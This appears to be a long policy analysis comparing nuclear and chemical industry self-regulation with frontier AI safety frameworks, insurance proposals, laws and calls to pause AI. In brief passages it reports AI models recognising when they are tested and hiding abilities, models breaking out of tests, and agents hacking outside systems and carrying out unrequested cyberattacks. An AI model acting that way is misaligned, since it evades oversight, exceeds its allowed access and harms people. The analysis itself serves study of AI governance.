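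The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully report great progress. But only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have shifted outside attention to non-members. They also concede that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

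In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Responsible Care representative answered that the association had since replaced the old codes. This was a fair point about the programme's future, but it did not rebut the findings. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

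### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists found much better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Their main method assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not affect accidents, yet a company under that pressure might also tighten its safety procedures. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

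If both sets of results are right, companies' exposure to one another's failures could explain the difference. An explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry's reputation, but a plant that emits slightly more than it should attracts little attention.

Barnett and King measured this exposure by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards almost nothing.

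Barnett and King think the programme achieved this through plant tours, openness and coordinated responses to accidents. If so, it protected the industry's reputation without necessarily making members cleaner. It may also have weakened their reason to police one another, since a company whose shares no longer fall when another company's plant explodes has less reason to demand changes there.

### What outside certification added

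From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and a sample of their plants, and had to renew their certification every three years. This answered the most common criticism of the programme, that companies assessed their own performance.

Third-party certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

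The most likely explanation is that the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. His research may have helped bring about the reform, but the later studies give little reason to think the reform worked.

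### Why one programme worked better

Participation rates do not explain why the two programs had different results. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO. Responsible Care had only 130 of about 1,500 chemical companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but these included most of the largest. They owned about a third of the plants, and the association's members produced most of the industry's output. Most of the critical adopters therefore joined in both industries. The absence of small companies also cannot explain why Responsible Care's members improved no faster than non-members.

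| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | The company itself, then outside auditors from 2005 |
| What they check | How the plant operates and performs | Whether the company has the required procedures |
| Result of doing badly | A low grade in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Mostly advice and mild pressure |
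| Exposure to others' accidents | Shared reputation and a legal duty to contribute to damages | Shared reputation |

Inspection seems to matter only when inspectors look at performance and a bad result has consequences. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 supports this, because the industry added outside checks but little penalty for a bad result. King and Lenox had already proposed that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". INPO's inspectors are mostly insiders, who know where a plant's staff are likely to hide problems, but they are backed by an outsider with the power to close the plant.

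The oil spill commission's other examples suggest that self-regulation can fail without such an outsider. American electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme that had let large investment banks assess their own risks, after some had badly misjudged the housing market. The oil spill commission chose these examples to argue for regulation, so they are not a fair sample.

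Shared exposure gave companies a reason to accept inspection and penalties. The law made that exposure permanent in the nuclear industry, whereas in the chemical industry it depended on public fear, which better public relations could reduce. But INPO also had far fewer members, and they competed less and used similar technology. A comparison of only two industries can't show how much each difference contributed.

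### Insurance for frontier AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance could play a similar part for frontier AI. Insurance can easily make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to prevent losses, such as by paying for safety research, monitoring customers, and charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them.

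Trout expects the greatest benefit where other incentives are weak. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Trout also thinks AI developers are likely to neglect catastrophic risks because they are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident.

Trout does not expect the market to correct this by itself, and sets four main conditions:

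- The law should require developers to buy cover.
- The requirement should encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.
- It should cover catastrophes, which ordinary policies often exclude, and leave out routine risks.
- It should not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns and that covers nobody else.

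The mutual insurer would do most to put AI developers in the nuclear operators' position. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would help to pay for it, so each would have a financial reason to want the others inspected. An association of AI developers such as the Frontier Model Forum can spread good practice but does not create this shared liability. A single specialised insurer would also avoid the underpricing of risk that critics of insurance have documented when insurers compete for customers.

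Critics also point to insurers that encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information. Premiums would be hard to set because there are few past AI catastrophes to base them on. A mutual with a handful of members could go bankrupt in a large enough disaster, so it too would have little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay. The proposal also depends on legislators to impose the mandate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

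## Safety frameworks at frontier AI companies

Since 2023, most of the leading frontier AI developers have published rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. A framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike American nuclear operators, these developers have no inspectors who grade them in front of their peers. Publishing a framework became common quickly enough to look like a norm cascade. Over the same period, however, developers weakened their promise to stop if they could not make a model safe, which had given the first frameworks much of their force.

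### From one framework to twelve

Frontier AI companies made their first shared safety promises through the White House in July 2023, when seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments. They agreed, for example, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. A company could therefore sign it without changing any product it was already selling.

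Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum that July, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum helps its members share research and information about threats, but it cannot inspect or punish them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, specified when the company would have to stop, which none of the eight commitments had done. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its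 risks below those thresholds.

| Date | Companies with a published framework | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | 2 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | 3 | Google DeepMind |
| December 2024 | 5 | Magic, Naver |
| March 2025 | 12 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| December 2025 | 12 | None |

Five companies published safety frameworks in the first sixteen months, and seven more did in the next three months. The Paris deadline explains this jump better than the example of the first five companies, since most of the seven published within days of the summit. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Mistral, the leading French developer, missed the deadline and still had no comparable framework at the end of 2025.

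Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the twelve frameworks is Chinese. China's developers have mostly accepted a different standard. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised testing, security and transparency but set no thresholds at which they would stop. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the closest Chinese counterpart to a Western framework.

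California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so the number of published frameworks is now a weaker indicator of what companies accept voluntarily.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model can do something specific and dangerous, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four such capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

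| If models can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for finding flaws, security controls | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections for more kinds of use, plus policy advice to governments | The same argument, even for well-funded teams of attackers |
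| Commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Public reports on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Security research, complete logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | Protection against state-backed thieves and the company's own chief executive |

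To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers give it parts of the dangerous task, or compare what people achieve with and without its help. When a model does poorly, the result is hard to interpret because the testers may not have drawn out everything it can do. In 2023 Anthropic specified some of its tests in advance, but it gave this up in October 2024, arguing that such tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. It has since relied on a written argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

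An appendix sets out the only two situations in which Anthropic must delay development and deployment. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the fourth threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it judges that it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until it matches them.

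Neither duty applies in a close race if even one serious competitor is careless, which is when a pause matters most to people who worry about AI. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its executives.

### Anthropic meets a threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the fourth threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what current models had done. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single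 model, while the declaration concerns the company's overall pace of research.

A company can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. Or the pace of progress might double, mainly in ways that AI itself plausibly explains. Doubling here means as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. Since gains in AI multiply, this is more than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently:

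normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double pace: 9 × 9 = 81

The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing overall pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up development of the next.

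Outsiders had already asked whether Anthropic was late. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version of the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Because the numbers were so close, the answer depended largely on judgement, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

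Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to five things under its own plan:

- completing ambitious research projects on security;
- logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, whether from people or from models;
- testing its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- finding weaknesses in its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
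- publishing its progress and findings, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had begun some of this work earlier and had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company met the goal on finding weaknesses, after comparing an automated system with its outside testers on its filters against biological weapons. METR had published its review of the August report on 5 November. On new measures, the company said in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement two days later. Anthropic did not stop training models, and its plan did not require it to.

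The version in force in 2025 was stricter. For a similar degree of acceleration, it required security good enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing the model, and it barred Anthropic from continuing training without adequate safeguards. The current version lists that level of security among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

### If a rival goes ahead

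Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of Anthropic's changes, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its own framework, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers take comparable ones.

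Some revisions narrowed a rule without mentioning competitors. OpenAI's April revision also removed mass persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security level had to withstand, eight days before releasing the first model that needed that level. It explained that the threats in question did not depend much on theft by employees. This may well be right, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the change was justified.

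Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not be sure of adequate safeguards. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses the same day, but Anthropic's stated reasons concern other developers, not the Pentagon. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced much of the old policy with detailed goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It kept some unconditional promises. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company must still maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

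Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, because a company that stopped alone might decline without achieving anything.

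But every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose five companies are training equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that stopping would barely reduce the danger, since the other four would continue, so all five continue. Each also judges for itself how careless its rivals are, and has a commercial reason to think the worst of them. Anthropic has tried to limit this temptation. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must acknowledge the total level of risk and get approval from both its board and an independent trust. OpenAI's conditions serve the same purpose. Such conditions make it harder for a company to loosen its rules quietly, but it can still do so openly.

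A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises a different objection, that people relied on the earlier promises. It notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Someone who joined Anthropic or spoke up for it because it had promised to stop has a reasonable complaint, even if the warning was in the text all along. Sunstein's account of norms helps explain why this matters beyond one company. A public promise is valuable partly because breaking it has consequences for the promiser, and if a firm known for its caution can withdraw one with few visible consequences, its competitors will expect to be able to do the same.

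### What studies of compliance have measured

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

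The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

The scores measure disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored zero, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether companies would have acted the same way without the commitments. The forum's members may have learned from one another, but they are also large companies with many staff and documents. AI developers have no record equivalent to the emissions reports that American factories had to file, which King and Lenox used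 to show that Responsible Care's members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, grades the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. The standard is demanding, since it comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management. But almost no company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, a finding that depends little on how strictly SaferAI marks. Most of the companies had promised in Seoul to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them.

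Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, doubt that good scores would prove much. The term "normalisation of deviance" comes from the study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. In January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart after launching in cold weather, killing seven astronauts. Barkett and colleagues find similar patterns at Three Mile Island and in the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They identify four causes: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, warnings that do not reach the people in charge, and overseers who become too close to those they oversee. They argue that all four are present at AI companies, so a developer can complete every step of its framework and still drift towards a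 disaster.

They collected no figures on AI companies' compliance and chose three organisations that failed. They concede that such cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly. Some evidence does fit their account. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

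Anthropic's record is more mixed. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to give the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk. Anthropic then loosened two of the standards it had missed, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin in the next version of the policy. However, it published the lapses itself, which would be unexpected in an organisation with structural secrecy, and its explanation that rushing makes tests worse is plausible.

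Outside review may be a better safeguard than either scores or self-criticism. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November METR had much more access, and its wider study found, as AP (2026) put it, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic could decide what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but readers have to take the reviewers' word. Nuclear inspectors also keep their grades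 private, but unlike METR, they are backed by a regulator.

### Laws that require a framework

Since 2025, governments have made parts of the voluntary norm compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Under a code of practice published in July 2025, they can show that they comply by writing a framework, defining levels of risk, and reporting on each model to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

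California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a certain size must publish a framework, follow it, explain any important change within 30 days and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost it up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

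These laws address one of the main weaknesses of voluntary frameworks, that a company could ignore its own without penalty. But under California's law the developer still chooses its thresholds and what to do when it reaches them. Requiring a company to follow what it writes also gives it a reason to write less, or to write more vaguely. Anthropic deals with laws such as California's in "separate compliance frameworks" rather than in its voluntary policy, so it is doubtful how far the state could hold the company to the better-known voluntary policy. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company that spends billions on training.

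The American federal government has relied more on testing than on frameworks. In June 2026 an executive order proposed a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to thirty days before release. The order said that the government did not intend to license models. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July. The legal website Lawfare concluded in October that the country had acquired a licensing system in practice. If so, the strongest restraint on a release that year came from officials using powers meant for another purpose, rather than from a company's own safety threshold.

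The White House returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

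The second and third layers address a gap in the 2023 commitments, which provided no means of checking whether anyone kept them. The concern was also practical, since several signatories had just disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. But the accord creates no legal duty, carries no penalty, and sets no threshold at which a company should stop. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", according to Basu. The accord resembles Responsible Care after 2005, when outside auditors checked procedures but not results.

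### Publishing and stopping

Whether safety frameworks amount to a norm cascade depends on whether the norm is that frontier developers should publish a framework or that they should not go ahead with a model whose risks they cannot contain.

The first norm was widely adopted. By March 2025 the critical adopters in the United States had all published some form of safety framework, including Meta and xAI, which had shown less interest in the subject than Anthropic. Chinese developers probably count as critical too, given how good their models are, and if so, the critical mass is incomplete. Adoption clearly accelerated, though largely because governments had set a deadline.

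Evidence that developers followed their peers is harder to find. The early frameworks resemble one another, and OpenAI published its first one three months after Anthropic, which suggests imitation but could also reflect a common circle of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how peer influence can work through hiring. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is quite believable, since a small number of researchers can choose among all the leading developers. But Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, and he gives no example that an outsider could check. Peer influence probably contributed to the first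 three frameworks, and government pressure to most of the rest.

Developers have changed some of their conduct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is how an if-then rule is meant to work. The safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions from biologists, so the companies gave something up by adding them. They might have added them without a framework, to avoid blame for an attack, but the frameworks had already specified what to test for and how to respond to the results.

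The second norm has weakened. Twenty companies accepted it in Seoul with no exception for what rivals did. Since then, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. Anthropic has replaced its pledge to stop with duties that apply only when it is well ahead or when all its serious competitors are careful. In Granovetter's terms, the latter duty gives Anthropic the highest possible threshold, because it depends on every serious competitor holding back too. Peer influence is evident, but it works against the norm, because each company cites what the others might do as its reason for not committing itself.

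In these clauses, developers have given up the promise to stop because they fear what would happen to the first company that kept it. Nobody has yet tested that fear. In the policy still in force in December 2026, Anthropic describes a developer that pauses to improve its safeguards while the others race on, and notes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

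## Public calls to halt or limit frontier AI development

A developer that is afraid to stop alone might accept a limit that also binds its rivals. Campaigners have publicly called for such limits three times since 2023 and collected tens of thousands of signatures, including those of Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The main developers accepted none of these proposals, much as the main military powers have refused to negotiate the weapons treaty that 130 governments support. In September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development on their own terms, which committed them to much less than the campaigners had asked for.

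### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, published an open letter on AI development in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

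Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the most famous signatories. The heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but neither company was a serious rival to OpenAI in large language models.

No leading developer paused after the open letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's existing plans, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that July.

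In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority". These executives would not pause development for six months, but they were willing to warn that their products might cause human extinction, most likely because the warning required nothing of them.

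### Red lines

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly's high-level week opened, the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The *Global Call* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on things that no AI system may do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations signed it. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and a few employees of frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton.

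The organisers begin with the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. They argue that nothing prevents a company from setting its own danger thresholds too high, or from setting none, and that a company that sets strict ones puts itself at a disadvantage, which a common threshold would remove.

The organisers deliberately left out the word "extinction". One of them explained that including it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They warned instead about losing "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons campaign whose vagueness is useful here too. One of their sample red lines repeats the weapons campaign's demand that no one use weapons that kill people without such control.

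The organisers hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. That September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei still described a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible deal world leaders might reach. There is little sign that governments will meet the year-end deadline.

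### Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted without "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the statement's release, and the Future of Life Institute later listed more than 71,000.

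Developers carried on. In July 2026 their own staff wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research".

### What the companies offered in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories explained that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not say when development should be slowed. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

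By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down if other leading laboratories did too. The report also said that OpenAI had already paused some development.

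The next day Amodei published an essay on the subject, and three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) quotes all four men in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The table adds Altman's remarks to staff, as the press reported them, and a line from Amodei's November follow-up essay.

| Who and when | What he offered | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI, 11 September | To slow the pace of development | "alongside other leading labs" (the report's wording) |
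| Amodei, Anthropic, 12 September | Slower progress, coordinated among companies in democracies | "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" |
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 12 September | "Dario is right" | None stated |
| Altman, 12 September | "we need to pace the frontier" | None stated |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 12 September | "the direction is correct" | "The details need working through" |
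| Amodei, November | "we would stop" | If he came to believe that AI could not be built safely |

None of them offered a halt, even a joint one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Every condition in the table except the last depends on competitors, and Anthropic alone would judge whether the last had been met.

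Altman had spoken to his staff before the essay appeared, and all four men were reacting to the same events, so their endorsements may not have been bandwagoning, even though they came within a day. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically that summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Berkowitz adds a political reason. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to be seen doing something about AI, and restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Musk is the most likely to have followed the others, since he was responding to the essay itself. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but this overlooks the 2023 letter.

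Peer influence is easier to see in a smaller promise, to admit outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting them work inside the company with access like an employee's, regardless of what other companies did. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators, though without the same access. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had a threshold of zero for admitting evaluators and OpenAI had a low one, but nobody has shown a threshold of zero for slowing down.

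The US government did not push the companies to slow down. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another ...". The one-page accord contains no commitment to slow down, and Basu summarises its terms as "press ahead". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump supports building data centres quickly and that a ten-person board is planned to oversee AI safety. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be useful in an emergency but would not limit AI development.

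### Terms an outsider could check

A norm cascade needs a recognisable standard, and these proposals differ a lot in how easily an outsider could tell whether a developer had complied.

The pause letter came closest to a demand whose compliance could be checked. It specified a minimum period and a reference model, and whether training has stopped is a yes-or-no question. But the comparison with GPT-4 was unclear. The letter used "more powerful" while the institute's explanation used "larger", which means something different, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret. A rival could not have known for certain whether its next model was covered. California lawmakers later chose a better measure. Their law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a number that a developer knows and an auditor can verify.

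The red lines organisers gave examples but deliberately endorsed none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples are clear enough, such as never giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others would be hard to apply, such as a ban on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A reader of the call pointed out that laboratories already use AI to write code and test models, and asked whether they could comply by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, which the example's wording would probably allow.

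The preamble to the superintelligence statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An outsider could perhaps test a finished system against this. But the statement would prohibit development, and a developer halfway through training cannot be sure whether the finished system will meet the definition. By the time a test could show that it did, the prohibition would have failed. The statement also does not name anyone to decide when scientific consensus or public buy-in has been reached.

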